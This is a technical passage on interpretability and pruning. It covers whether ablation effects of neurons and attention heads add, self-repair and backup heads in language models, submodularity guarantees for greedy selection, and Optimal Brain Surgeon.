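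### Effects that add almost exactly

In Yavuz's first experiment, Qwen3-0.6B answered ten questions about capital cities by choosing between two options, such as Paris and Stockholm. For each question, he zeroed every subset of the 12 neurons and compared the drop in the logit margin with the additive estimate. He then fitted a straight line through the origin. A slope of 1 means the estimates are the right size on average, and R² is the share of the variation in the measured effects that the line explains.

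The slope was 1.00 and R² was 0.99. Twelve neurons form 66 pairs, or 660 over the ten questions, and no pair had an interaction larger than 5% of the whole group's effect. Repeating the selection on ten new questions gave R² between 0.989 and 0.996, and again no pair's interaction exceeded 5%.

These effects add up about as closely as they could in a real network, but the neurons show no sign of carrying information about any particular capital. Giving them their values from other capital questions hardly changes the margin. Their activations are typically about 2.5 in size and differ by only about 0.12 from their average on the other questions. One neuron in layer 14 had the largest single effect on all ten questions, even when the two options swapped places. The group seems to supply a nearly constant signal that the model relies on to answer correctly, whatever the question. Good additivity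 therefore doesn't show what a group of neurons does.

It was also a favourable case for adding effects, because zeroing all 12 neurons lowered the margin by only about a quarter.

### A sum that is too large

The second experiment involved larger changes. Yavuz wrote 20 two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", where the model has to identify Simba before it can answer Scar. He tested each model on the 10 or 11 questions it could answer. For each question, he patched 12 neurons with their activations from a prompt that asked only the first step, such as "Who is the main character of The Lion King?", and measured the margin between the final answer and the first-step answer (Scar and Simba in this example).

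Patching all 12 neurons usually made the model prefer the intermediate answer, in this case Simba. This happened for 10 of 11 questions in Qwen3-1.7B, 10 of 11 in Llama-3.2-1B and 8 of 10 in Gemma-3-1B. Patching 12 random neurons never did it. The additive estimate still predicted most of the variation between subsets, but it was too large:

| Model | R² | Slope | Pairs with a large interaction |
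|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.90 | 0.78 | 4 of 726 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.89 | 0.80 | 7 of 726 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.84 | 0.83 | 11 of 660 |

A slope of 0.8 means that a typical subset has about four fifths of its predicted effect. Few pairs interact noticeably, but many small interactions can add up to an error of this size, as weak correlations did in an earlier example.

Suppose each of 12 neurons has a single effect of 1, and any two together have an effect of 1.93 instead of 2. If there are no interactions beyond pairs, a subset of k neurons has an effect of

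k − 0.07 · k(k − 1)/2.

For all 12 neurons, that is 12 − 66 × 0.07 = 7.38. Each pair's interaction is less than 1% of this, far below what would count as large. Yet a line fitted to all 4,096 subsets has a slope of 0.79 and an R² of 0.89, almost the same as in Llama-3.2-1B.

The example also shows that the slope can understate the error for the whole group. The effect of all 12 neurons is 62% of the sum of their single-neuron effects, lower than the 79% implied by the slope. The fit mostly reflects subsets of four to eight neurons, which make up about 85% of the subsets and contain fewer pairs than the full group.

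The real neurons have unequal effects, and their interactions need not be spread evenly over all pairs. Interactions among three or more neurons could also lower the slope without showing up in any pair. The test for pairs was also not very sensitive. Yavuz counted an interaction as large only if it exceeded both 5% of the group's effect and three times the numerical noise. He ran these models in bfloat16, a low-precision number format, and repeated measurements of the same subset differed by up to 0.125 to 0.5 logits, depending on the model. With noise of 0.5 logits, an interaction has to exceed 1.5 logits to count as large, which is half the total effect of a group that lowers the margin by 3 logits.

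### Different subsets that change the same answer

Changing the preferred answer rarely required the whole group. On the Lion King question, the smallest subset that changed it had four neurons in Qwen3-1.7B, eight in Llama-3.2-1B and seven in Gemma-3-1B. On other questions a single neuron was sometimes enough. For questions where the whole group changed the answer, Yavuz also looked for two non-overlapping subsets that each changed it. He found them for 3 of 10 questions in Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 in Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 in Gemma-3-1B.

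Two separate groups of neurons can each be enough to change the answer even if effects add exactly, so finding two such groups doesn't by itself show redundancy. Suppose the margin is 2 and each of 12 neurons lowers it by 0.5. Any five neurons are then enough to change the answer, and the 12 contain two separate groups of five.

There is some evidence that effects overlap, though. If effects add up and no neuron in the group works against the others, two separate subsets can each change the answer only if the whole group's effect is more than twice the margin. On the seven questions analysed in all three models, the median effect of the whole group was 1.83 times the margin in Llama-3.2-1B and 1.80 times in Gemma-3-1B, so at most three questions in each model can have an effect above twice the margin. Yet separate subsets each changed the answer for four questions in Llama-3.2-1B and five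 in Gemma-3-1B. For at least one of those questions in Llama-3.2-1B and two in Gemma-3-1B, either the effects overlap or some neurons push the other way.

Separate subsets were more common when the model was less sure of its answer. They existed for 13 of 15 questions with a margin below 4, but for only 4 of 13 with a larger margin. That fits the simple explanation, since a small margin takes fewer neurons to overcome. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the results, so the exact split deserves little weight.

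The scores also apply only to the question on which he measured them. When he rephrased a question, the subsets' effects kept nearly the same ranking, with rank correlations of 0.97 to 0.98. But on different questions, the same 12 neurons lowered the margin by only 9% to 18% of its original size, compared with 152% to 189% on their own question.

These are small experiments by one author, on models much smaller than those in current use. His selection of neurons limits the results more seriously. They suggest that effects nearly add among neurons that already matter individually, but they provide little evidence about neurons that matter only together.

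### Six neurons with almost no effect on their own

Shilov and colleagues tested their group of six neurons on 100 prompts where they already knew it was important. When they kept all six neurons and zeroed nearly everything else in the six layers, the mean KL divergence from the original prediction was 0.06. Removing any one of the six left the divergence between 0.06 and 0.07, but removing all six raised it to 4.56.

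Removing any one of the six neurons raises the KL divergence by at most about 0.01, so the additive estimate for removing all six is a rise of at most about 0.06, to 0.12. The actual rise is 4.50, about 75 times as large. Even if rounding hid another 0.01 for each neuron, the actual rise would be more than 37 times the estimate.

Removing only the neurons in layers 5 and 14 raises the KL divergence to 0.65, and also removing the one in layer 12 raises it to 2.20. The effect of removing the layer-14 neuron depends almost entirely on which of the other five are still in place. Removing it adds at most about 0.01 to the KL divergence when all five are present, but 3.88 when none are (from 0.68 to 4.56).

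This neuron is replaceable even in a small subset. Keeping only the two neurons in layers 5 and 12 gives a KL divergence of about 0.2, so they can produce most of the effect without it. Shilov and colleagues call this "redundant voting", meaning that the neurons contribute unequally and can partly replace one another.

### How the measure changes the result

The curvature of the KL divergence, like that of the loss in an earlier example, can produce a 75-fold gap even when the neurons' effects on the logits add exactly, so the gap does not prove that these neurons interact strongly.

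For small changes in the logits, the KL divergence grows with the square of the change. If six neurons each shift the logits by the same small amount in the same direction, removing all six has 36 times the effect of removing one. Adding up the single-neuron effects gives six times the effect of removing one, which is a sixth of the true effect.

For larger shifts the gap can be much wider. If a model gives its prediction a probability close to 1, the KL divergence stays near zero until the ablations have removed most of the prediction's margin, and then climbs quickly. For example, a model might only have to choose between words that begin with a vowel and words that begin with a consonant, and favour the vowel words by a margin of 9.4. The neurons in layers 5 and 14 might contribute 4.6 each to that margin, the one in layer 12 might contribute 2.2, and the other three might contribute 2.5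 in total. In this example, removing a neuron subtracts its contribution regardless of which others have been removed. The table adds a constant 0.06 for the damage from zeroing the rest of the six layers.

| Neurons removed | Measured KL | KL if effects on the margin add |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Any one | 0.06 to 0.07 | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| Layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 | 2.19 |
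| All except layer 14 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| All except layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| All except layers 5 and 12 | About 0.2 | 0.15 |
| All six | 4.56 | 4.57 |

Because the example fits well, we can't tell from the KL values whether the neurons interact inside the network or the measure alone creates the gap. The fit doesn't show that the real effects on the margin add, since the example has enough adjustable numbers to make a good fit unsurprising and treats 100 different prompts as one. Measuring the logit margin for the same 64 subsets would help to distinguish the two explanations.

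The choice of measure could also have reversed the result for the capital questions. If those 12 neurons had equal, additive effects on the logits, and those effects were small, the KL divergence from zeroing all 12 would be about 12 times the sum of the divergences from zeroing each one alone. KL divergence would therefore make the neurons look highly redundant even though their effects on the logits add up exactly.

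For someone who wants to delete neurons without changing the model's predictions, the six neurons are redundant whether or not their effects on the margin add, because any one of them can be removed safely but removing all six is unsafe. If the effects on the margin do add, a simple remedy is to sum them before converting the total into a KL divergence.

Some groups of neurons don't look redundant when measured by KL divergence. Shilov and colleagues ran the same test on seven neurons, in four layers, that help the model repeat a name from earlier in the prompt. Removing a single neuron in layer 23 raised the mean KL divergence from 0.05 to 7.37, so the other six can't replace it. That neuron may produce most of the group's effect by itself, or the others may depend on it; its single-neuron effect is consistent with both. Either way, one-shot ranking would find it easily, but could miss all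 six neurons in the "an" group if it ranked them by KL divergence.

### Later components that compensate

In both experiments, a neuron's effect includes how later layers respond to its removal. Later components often partly compensate for an ablated one, which interpretability researchers call self-repair. An important component can therefore seem to matter little when it is ablated alone, because the components that compensate for it are still intact.

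McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied this in a 7-billion-parameter language model, using prompts that ask for facts. They measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. The total effect is how much that logit falls when they ablate the layer and let the outputs of later layers change as a result.

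For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because an ablation also removes information that later layers use. In one example, ablating the attention in layer 18 made the attention in layer 20 contribute more to the same answer. Some later MLPs that normally lowered the top answer's logit also lowered it less. The researchers named this compensation the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grows new heads when one is cut off.

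Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same thing for single attention heads on ordinary text. If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Heads in the later layers of many models showed some self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied widely between tokens. On some tokens it exceeded the head's own contribution, so ablating the head improved the prediction.

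Normalisation is part of the cause. Removing a head usually shrinks the residual stream, so normalisation amplifies the remaining outputs. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this compensates for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as a rough guide.

Another cause is neurons that partly cancel what an earlier head wrote. When that head is ablated, there is less to cancel, and the neurons stop cancelling. When one head was ablated in Llama-7B, the neuron in the last MLP that responded most made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. Which neurons respond depends on the prompt. In Pythia-160M, a much smaller model, no neuron was among the ten strongest responders on more than 16% of the tokens where self-repair was greatest.

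### What self-repair does to single effects

An example from Rushing and Nanda shows why single effects don't add up to the joint effect when one component partly cancels another. One component adds 1 to a logit, and a later one subtracts 70% of whatever the first wrote, leaving a total of 0.3. Ablating the first lowers the logit by only 0.3, because the subtraction stops too. Ablating the second raises the logit by 0.7, so its single effect is −0.7. Ablating both lowers the logit by 0.3, but the single effects add up to −0.4. The difference of 0.7 is the interaction, and it equals the amount of self-repair.

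Someone pruning this network would delete the second component first, because its removal seems to help. The effect of removing the first component would then rise from 0.3 to 1.

Rushing and Nanda argue that self-repair may do little harm when the aim is to find important components. A few components matter far more than the rest, so they would stand out even if self-repair hid much of their effect. But the amount of self-repair differs between components, which can change the order of those near the cut-off. Their argument is also only about which components to select, so it doesn't show that adding up the components' single effects gives a good estimate of their joint effect.

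Adding up single effects works worst with backup components, which contribute little until another component is missing. In GPT-2 small, three attention heads copy the name of the person receiving an object in sentences like "John gave a drink to". *Conditional Co-Ablation* reports that removing all three lowers the logit margin by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate. These three heads and their eight backups are the eleven heads mentioned earlier.

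No score based only on a component's activation, slope and single effect in the intact network can reliably find such backups, because a completely inactive backup looks the same as a component with no function. *Conditional Co-Ablation* therefore ranks heads by how much their effect grows once the three main heads are removed. This ranking placed a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score measured on the intact model.

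The researchers also removed other sets of three heads at similar depths whose removal did similar damage. The success rate fell to about 40%, so the backups respond to the loss of the main heads rather than to damage in general. However, the method requires knowing the main heads in advance, and the experiment covers attention heads, not individual neurons.

### Compensation that is already present

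Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the components that compensate for an ablation are often already active before it, although the word "repair" suggests that they switch on afterwards. They studied four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that had to judge whether a statement was true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the total effect on the answer. The researchers gradually changed the activations of these neurons from their normal values to their values on a matching statement with the opposite answer, and measured how much each later component contributed.

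Within this range, most later components responded roughly in a straight line:

E(λ) = c + γλ,

where E is the component's contribution to the correct answer and λ is the strength of the core's signal, from 1 for its normal value to −1 for the opposite one. The constant c is what the component contributes when λ is zero. If γ is negative, the component works against the core neurons and contributes more as their signal weakens. Of 81 components, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the contributions at two strengths in between, with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model.

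On this account, an ablation removes a signal that later neurons were already opposing, rather than triggering a repair. The amount of compensation then depends on how much the ablation changes the core neuron's activation. Setting a neuron to zero changes its activation by a different amount on each prompt, and sometimes moves it far outside its normal range, which may be one reason self-repair looks so noisy.

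In models with two core neurons, Ahmad and colleagues found that a small change to both neurons moved later components by more than the two separate changes combined. The effects would have added exactly if the later components had responded linearly. The researchers attribute the excess to the part of the signal that one core neuron still carries when only the other is changed.

They also found a much smaller role for normalisation than Rushing and Nanda did, at most 4.5% of the compensation they examined. The two figures measure different things, because replacing a neuron's value with its value on the opposite statement needn't shrink the residual stream, whereas ablating a head usually does. The newer experiments also cover only one task, and the researchers looked for components whose output weights clearly promote or suppress words related to truth and falsehood, so the results don't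 show how common such opposition is among neurons in general.

Self-repair also changes as more components are removed. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes removing ten retrieval heads, which copy information from earlier in the prompt, one at a time from Pythia-410M. The backup response grew with each removal, partly because heads that normally suppress copying did so less and less. By the tenth removal they had almost stopped suppressing it, so they could do little more to compensate for further removals. Adding up single-head effects measured on the intact model assumes that all of this compensation is still available at every removal.

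## Re-scoring after each choice: stepwise greedy selection

Removing one neuron can change the effects of the others, so stepwise greedy selection measures those effects again after every removal. This takes much more computation, as worked out at the start. The method can run in two directions, and each can miss groups that the other finds. Under some conditions it provably finds a group nearly as good as the best one, and under stricter conditions a single ranking does too, though trained networks often violate these conditions.

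### Two directions

Backward removal is the stepwise pruning described earlier, which starts with the full network and repeatedly deletes the neuron that currently matters least. Forward selection starts with all the neurons under study ablated. It tries restoring each one separately, keeps the one that helps most, and repeats.

Both procedures end with a set K of neurons to keep. Write F(K) for the value of that set, meaning how much better the network does with K in place than with every neuron ablated. The gain from adding neuron i to K is then

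F(i | K) = F(K and i) − F(K).

In the earlier example, A and B are duplicates worth 10, C is worth 1 and D is worth 2. To keep two neurons, backward removal deletes A and then C, as before, which leaves B and D with a value of 12. Forward selection first adds A for a gain of 10. B would then add nothing, so forward selection adds D and also reaches 12, the best possible value.

Now suppose that A and B are worth 10 together and nothing apart. Backward removal keeps both, because deleting either one while the other is present lowers the value by 10, and it deletes C and D instead. Forward selection starts from an empty network, where neither A nor B adds anything alone, so it picks D. Adding A or B alone still gains nothing, so it then picks C, for a total value of 3 instead of 10.

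Backward removal can also miss the best choice. If the jointly needed pair contributes only 2.5, it is best to delete both A and B and keep C and D. But deleting A causes a loss of 2.5 at every step, so backward removal deletes C for a loss of 1 and then D for a loss of 2. It never tests deleting B after A, which would cause no further loss.

| Network | Best value | One-shot ranking | Backward removal | Forward selection |
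|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B redundant, worth 10 | 12 | 3 | 12 | 12 |
| A and B jointly needed, worth 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| A and B jointly needed, worth 2.5 | 3 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3 |

The one-shot ranking in the table uses single-neuron effects on the intact network. In these examples, backward re-scoring improves on that ranking only when neurons are redundant.

Forward selection also avoids an earlier problem in attribution, where a stepwise search for the most damaging pair to ablate misses the duplicates A and B. Forward selection starts from an empty network and finds A at once, but then skips B. It therefore identifies neurons that are enough to produce a behaviour but may leave out others that contribute to it.

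### Diminishing returns

A value function is submodular if a neuron's gain never grows as other neurons are added:

F(i | S) ≥ F(i | T) whenever T contains all of S and i is in neither.

The redundant pair fits this definition, since B's gain falls from 10 to 0 once A is chosen. The jointly needed pair violates it, because B's gain rises from 0 to 10.

Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved in 1978 that forward selection reaches at least 1 − 1/e of the best possible value, about 63%, if F is submodular, starts at zero and never falls when a neuron is added. Let K* be the best group of k neurons and S the group chosen so far. Adding all of K* to S would bring the value to at least F(K*). Because F is submodular, this would add at most the sum of the gains from adding each member of K* to S separately. At least one member must therefore add 1/k or more of the gap between F(S) and F(K*), and forward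 selection picks a neuron at least that good. Each step closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap, so after k steps at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the original gap is left. This is 33.5% for six neurons and below 1/e for any k.

The guarantee is weak for pruning because it applies to the value kept. If the full network has a value of 100 and the best group keeps 99, forward selection might keep only 63 and still meet the guarantee, which would make the damage 37 instead of 1.

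### Curvature and the single ranking

Diminishing returns also limit how wrong a sum of single values can be. The limit depends on the curvature c, which measures how far a neuron's gain can fall:

1 − c = the smallest value of F(i | all other neurons) / F(i) over all neurons i,

leaving out neurons with no value of their own. The numerator is the gain from adding i last, which is the same as its single effect Δ(i) on the intact network. The denominator is its value in an otherwise empty network. If c is 0, the gains never change and effects add. If c is 1, at least one neuron loses all its value when the others are present, as each duplicate does.

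For any submodular F that never falls,

(1 − c) · Σ F(i) ≤ F(K) ≤ Σ F(i), summing over the neurons in K.

To prove this, we add the neurons of K one at a time, so F(K) is the sum of their gains. Neuron i's gain is at most F(i), its gain when added first, and no smaller than its gain when added last, which is at least (1 − c) · F(i). Summing these bounds over K gives the result.

One-shot ranking therefore reaches at least 1 − c of the best value. Let T contain the k neurons with the highest single values. F(T) is at least (1 − c) times the sum of those values. That sum is at least as large as the sum for the best group K*, which is at least F(K*). When c is below 0.37, this guarantee is stronger than 63%, but that doesn't make ranking better than stepwise selection, because the 63% holds for every curvature and is too low when c is small.

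The same reasoning bounds the damage from deleting a group S. Restoring the deleted neurons one by one gives gains between Δ(i) and F(i), and F(i) is at most Δ(i)/(1 − c). Hence

Σ Δ(i) ≤ Δ(S) ≤ Σ Δ(i) / (1 − c).

With diminishing returns, the true damage is between 1 and 1/(1 − c) times the additive estimate. Deleting the k neurons with the lowest single effects therefore does at most 1/(1 − c) times as much damage as deleting the k neurons whose joint removal does the least. For c = 0.2, that is at most 25% more damage, which is a far more useful bound than one on the value kept.

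To compute c, we measure each neuron's effect twice, once alone and once as the only neuron missing. These measurements don't test whether returns diminish for all the groups in between. A single neuron can also badly weaken the bound. For example, one pair of exact duplicates makes c equal to 1, even if the effects of the other 86,014 neurons in the earlier example add perfectly.

### Weak submodularity

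Das and Kempe (2011) relaxed the requirement of diminishing returns. Their submodularity ratio, γ, is the largest number for which

γ · F(S | L) ≤ Σ F(i | L), summing over the neurons i in S,

holds for every set L drawn from the selected neurons and every set S of at most k others. It compares what a group adds together with what its members add separately. For a function that never falls, γ lies between 0 and 1, and forward selection reaches at least 1 − e^(−γ) of the best value. That is 63% for γ = 1, 39% for γ = 0.5 and about 10% for γ = 0.1. A pair that works only together has γ = 0, which leaves no guarantee at all.

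El Halabi, Srinivas and Lacoste-Julien (2022), in *Data-Efficient Structured Pruning via Submodular Optimization*, applied this theory to neurons. Their method keeps k neurons in a layer and finds new weights for the next layer, so that the next layer's inputs change as little as possible. Let A be the table of the layer's activations on a sample of inputs and W the next layer's weights. The value of a set S is

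F(S) = ‖AW‖² − min ‖AW − A_S W̃‖²,

where A_S contains only the activations of the kept neurons, the minimum is over all new weights W̃, and ‖·‖² adds up the squared entries. In other words, F(S) is how much of the next layer's original input the kept neurons can reproduce.

The algorithm is forward selection. Starting with no neurons, it tries adding each one, computes the best new weights for the enlarged set, and keeps the neuron that lets the set reproduce the most of the full layer's contribution. The new weights merge each deleted neuron's contribution into the kept neurons that best approximate it. Because the algorithm updates the previous solution at each step instead of solving from scratch, selecting k neurons takes roughly as much computation as k passes through the next layer. The same run also gives the selection for every smaller k.

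Because the weights are refitted, adding a neuron can never lower F, but a neuron may raise F more once others have been chosen. Suppose neuron a's activation is the sum of a large signal and an unrelated small one, neuron b carries only the large signal, and the next layer uses only the small one. If the large signal has 99 times the variance of the small one, a alone reproduces 1% of the small signal and b alone reproduces none of it. Subtracting b from a reproduces all of it, so γ is at most 0.01.

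El Halabi and colleagues prove that γ is positive if the activations in every set of 2k neurons are linearly independent, meaning that none is an exact weighted sum of the others. This is likely when there are more input samples than neurons. In some convolutional layers, they found that the condition held only when k was 1% of the channels or less, because the image patches overlap. The method still worked well there, so the condition is stricter than it needs to be.

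They also prove that when k of n neurons are kept, the squared error in the next layer's inputs is at most e^(−γk/n) times the original inputs' squared size. This bound decays exponentially in k, but k can't exceed n, so even with γ = 1 and every neuron kept, it allows a squared error of 37%, although the true error is zero.

The experiments are more encouraging. El Halabi and colleagues pruned three image classifiers using 512 unlabelled training images and no fine-tuning. On LeNet, a small network that reads handwritten digits, their method beat every alternative, including a forward selection by Ye and colleagues (2020) that adds back the channel that lowers the loss most. On the larger ResNet56 and VGG11, the best versions of their method again performed best, but methods that score channels separately nearly matched them over most of the range once their weights were refitted too. Refitting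 improved every method except the one by Ye and colleagues. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from refitting the weights after the choice, and less from choosing neurons jointly.

### Why a whole network may break the conditions

In El Halabi and colleagues' measure, the next layer's inputs depend linearly on the neurons, and adding a neuron can't make the score worse. Neither is true of a network's loss. In the earlier example of three neurons that contribute 2, −2 and 1 to an output with a target of 1, the third neuron alone brings the squared error to 0, and restoring the second raises it to 4. Because adding a neuron can increase the error, the guarantees don't apply. If we want to keep one neuron, forward selection keeps the third. Backward removal deletes that neuron first, because its single effect is the smallest, and ends up with an error of 1.

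Gates and later neurons also create groups of neurons that have an effect only together, for which γ can be zero. Forward selection would also start poorly from an entirely empty network, because it would make its first choices in the collapsed state that Ghorbani and Zou's early stopping skips, where single filters make almost no difference. Both forward methods above avoid this by emptying one layer at a time.

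El Halabi and colleagues extend their bound to the network's output by assuming that the later layers can amplify a change by at most a fixed factor. This multiplies the bound by the square of that factor, so the result is not very informative if the factor is large.

### The two best measurements

Cover showed in 1974 that the two best single measurements need not form the best pair, even if their errors are independent given the true answer.

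Suppose, for example, that half of all patients are ill and two medical tests are available. Test 1 is wrong for 20% of ill patients and 20% of healthy patients. Test 2 never gives a false alarm but misses half of those who are ill, so it is wrong for 25% of patients overall. If we can use only one test, we should choose test 1.

With two tests whose errors are independent, the order reverses:

| Tests | Patients misdiagnosed |
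|---|---|
| Test 1 twice | 20% |
| Test 1 and test 2 | 15% |
| Test 2 twice | 12.5% |

Repeating test 1 doesn't help, because we have to guess whenever the two results disagree. Repeating test 2 halves the number of missed cases. Stepwise selection starts with test 1, re-scores the rest, adds test 2 and ends at 15%. Re-scoring avoids the worst pair but can't undo the choice of test 1.

The interaction comes from the choice of measure, as it did with the loss and the KL divergence earlier. If the errors are independent, each result shifts the log-odds of illness by a fixed amount, and those shifts add. The error rate depends only on whether the total ends up above or below the decision threshold, so the effects of individual results on it don't add.

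### What re-scoring gains in practice

Re-scoring has helped in the few direct tests of it, though not always by much. Molchanov and colleagues found that remeasuring filters' effects during pruning worked clearly better than ranking the filters once. Asiaee tested a single re-scoring on the image classifier with the off-diagonal ratio of 0.849, which indicates strong coupling between units. Asiaee replaced 128 of the 256 units in the last hidden layer with constants, either all at once or in two batches of 64 with re-scoring in between. Of the 8,128 pairs among the 128 removed units, 4,096 have one unit in each batch, so re-scoring once can account for interactions in about half of the pairs.

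The main test was interchange-intervention accuracy. This test replaces some of the remaining units' activations with their values on another image, makes the same replacement in the original network, and measures how often the two networks choose the same class. Re-scoring raised this accuracy from 58.4% to 61.4% and lowered the KL divergence between the two networks from 0.710 to 0.597.

Changing the score helped more than re-scoring did. Ranking the units once, by the variance of their activations times the squared length of their output weights, gave 67.5% accuracy and a KL divergence of 0.431, compared with 53.8% accuracy for a random selection. Re-scoring therefore improves the results from a given score but doesn't make up for a poor one, at least with a single extra round.

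The selection method can also make little difference. In a separate test on DeiT-Tiny, a small image-classifying transformer, Asiaee removed up to three quarters of the neurons in the last block's MLP and fine-tuned the model for ten epochs. With all six selection methods, including random choice, the final accuracy was within 0.7 percentage points of the original 84.62%. The highest accuracy, 85.30%, came from keeping a random quarter of the neurons, though each setting was run only once. Random removal had done little harm even before fine-tuning, so a better search could have improved almost nothing in this block.

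Forward selection can also be used for attribution. In *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) choose one MLP neuron per layer, from the first layer to the last. At each layer they add the neuron that gives the highest joint score with those already chosen. To score a group, they raise its neurons together from zero to their actual activations and average the slopes along the way. They then multiply the sum of the activations by the sum of the average slopes.

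That product differs from the group's effect even when the neurons' effects add. Two neurons with activations of 3 and 1 and constant slopes of 1 and 2 contribute 3 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 5 to the output, but their joint score is (3 + 1) × (1 + 2) = 12. The extra 7 comes from multiplying each neuron's activation by the other's slope, and doesn't reflect any interaction between them.

The method still finds neurons that affect accuracy. In one transformer, zeroing the chosen neurons lowered accuracy by 2.4%, compared with 0.5% for neurons chosen by an earlier path-based method. In a transformer trained differently, the drops were 26.5% and 15.7%. Wang and colleagues also tried zeroing the most active neuron in each layer, which lowered accuracy even less. Neither alternative ranks neurons once by the same joint score, so the benefit could come from the score itself or from updating it after each choice.

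### Scores that go stale across layers

Removing neurons from an early layer changes the inputs of every later layer, so scores computed on the intact network are out of date for those later layers. El Halabi and colleagues tested how much this matters by pruning layers either independently or in order, updating the activations after each one. Pruning in order was better for LeNet (four pruned layers) and much better for ResNet56 (27), but made little difference for VGG11 (nine). The best version overall used the updated activations but tried to reproduce the next layer's original inputs, so that each layer could correct some of the error left by earlier ones.

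Song, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Based Sparse Activation in Large Language Models*, studied stale scores in language models that save computation by switching off a different set of neurons for each token. They score each neuron by multiplying its activation by its gradient, and switching off neurons in earlier layers changes both values for neurons in later layers.

In Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion parameters, switching off neurons in earlier layers substantially changed the summed scores of a layer. Oddly, the changes were largest when only a few neurons were off. Song and colleagues explain that small errors easily reorder the lowest-scoring neurons when few are off, but this would explain why the ranking changed, not why the sum changed more.

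The appendix to *Attribution-Based Sparse Activation in Large Language Models* reports that between 94% and 95% of neurons' scores fell after earlier neurons were switched off. This makes the selection worse only if some scores fall much more than others, because an equal percentage fall would leave the ranking unchanged. Selection errors are more likely among the 10,240 neurons of an MLP, where thousands of scores lie close to the cut-off, than among 32 attention heads. The appendix also reports larger errors in models that run attention and the MLP one after the other than in Phi-2, which runs them side by side.

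Re-scoring layer by layer would fix this but needs repeated forward and backward passes. Song and colleagues instead add a correction to each neuron's score, all in one go:

½ · |xᵢ| · √(Σ gₖ²),

where xᵢ is the neuron's activation and the sum runs over the slopes gₖ of all neurons in its layer. They derive an upper bound on the error that switching off neuron i causes in a later layer's selection, and use half of it because measured errors in Phi-2 averaged about half the bound.

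On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite false answers, Llama-3-8B with half its neurons active scored 24.5 on BLEU with the correction and 4.2 without it. The full model scored 26.5. BLEU measures word overlap with a reference answer and is crude here. In one example it fell from 6.73 to 1.70 although the answer stayed fluent and true.

It is less clear that the gain comes from correcting stale scores. The square root is the same for every neuron in a layer, so within a layer the correction favours neurons with large activations. If all 10,240 slopes in one of Phi-2's MLPs had the same size, the correction would be about 50 times as large as the score it corrects, and the ranking would nearly match a ranking by activation size. The corrected score did clearly better than that simpler ranking, at 29.6 against 25.3 in Phi-2 with half the neurons active, so the slopes are probably very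 uneven. But the formula contains no term for any particular pair of neurons, so it can't account for which neurons would become more important once another is switched off.

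## Pruning methods that model the interactions

Pruning methods can use cross terms to better choose which weights or neurons to delete together and to adjust the remaining ones to compensate. Optimal Brain Surgeon (1992) mostly uses them to adjust the remaining weights. Later methods also use them to choose deletions jointly, which helped a lot in some small networks but hardly at all in a larger one. Many of these methods delete single weights, but the same formulas work for neurons if each neuron has a coefficient that is 1 while the neuron is present and 0 once it is deleted.

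### Optimal Brain Surgeon

Hassibi and Stork's *Second order derivatives for network pruning* (1992) makes the same assumptions as Optimal Brain Damage, except that it keeps the cross terms. What remains of the Taylor series is the Hessian, the full matrix H of second derivatives with respect to the weights. Deleting weight i means changing it by −wᵢ, while all the other weights are free to move. The best overall change δw solves

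minimise ½ Σ Hⱼₖ δwⱼ δwₖ, summing over all j and k, with δwᵢ = −wᵢ.

The solution uses the inverse matrix, H⁻¹. Every other weight j changes by

δwⱼ = −wᵢ · [H⁻¹]ⱼᵢ / [H⁻¹]ᵢᵢ,

and the error rises by the saliency of weight i,

Lᵢ = wᵢ² / (2[H⁻¹]ᵢᵢ).

Without cross terms, [H⁻¹]ᵢᵢ is 1/Hᵢᵢ, the other weights do not change, and the saliency is the same as in Optimal Brain Damage. With two weights, 1/[H⁻¹]₁₁ equals H₁₁ − H₁₂²/H₂₂. A cross term of either sign therefore lowers the saliency, because adjusting the second weight can offset part of the increase in loss.

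For example, let weights A, B and C all equal 1. A and B each have a second derivative of 2 and share a cross derivative of 1.8. C has a second derivative of 1 and no cross derivatives.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency without cross terms | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Saliency in Optimal Brain Surgeon | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.5 |
| The same, after deleting A and adjusting B | – | 3.61 | 0.5 |

Optimal Brain Damage deletes C first, whereas Optimal Brain Surgeon deletes A or B and raises the other from 1 to 1.9. Adding Optimal Brain Surgeon's saliencies still underestimates the effect of deleting both A and B. Each scores 0.19, for a sum of 0.38, but deleting both raises the error by 3.80, because each score is low only if the other weight remains to compensate.

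Hassibi and Stork delete one weight, adjust all the others, recompute the inverse Hessian and repeat until even the smallest saliency is no longer small compared with the error. This greedy search accounts for how each deletion affects the surviving weights, but it doesn't look ahead to later deletions.

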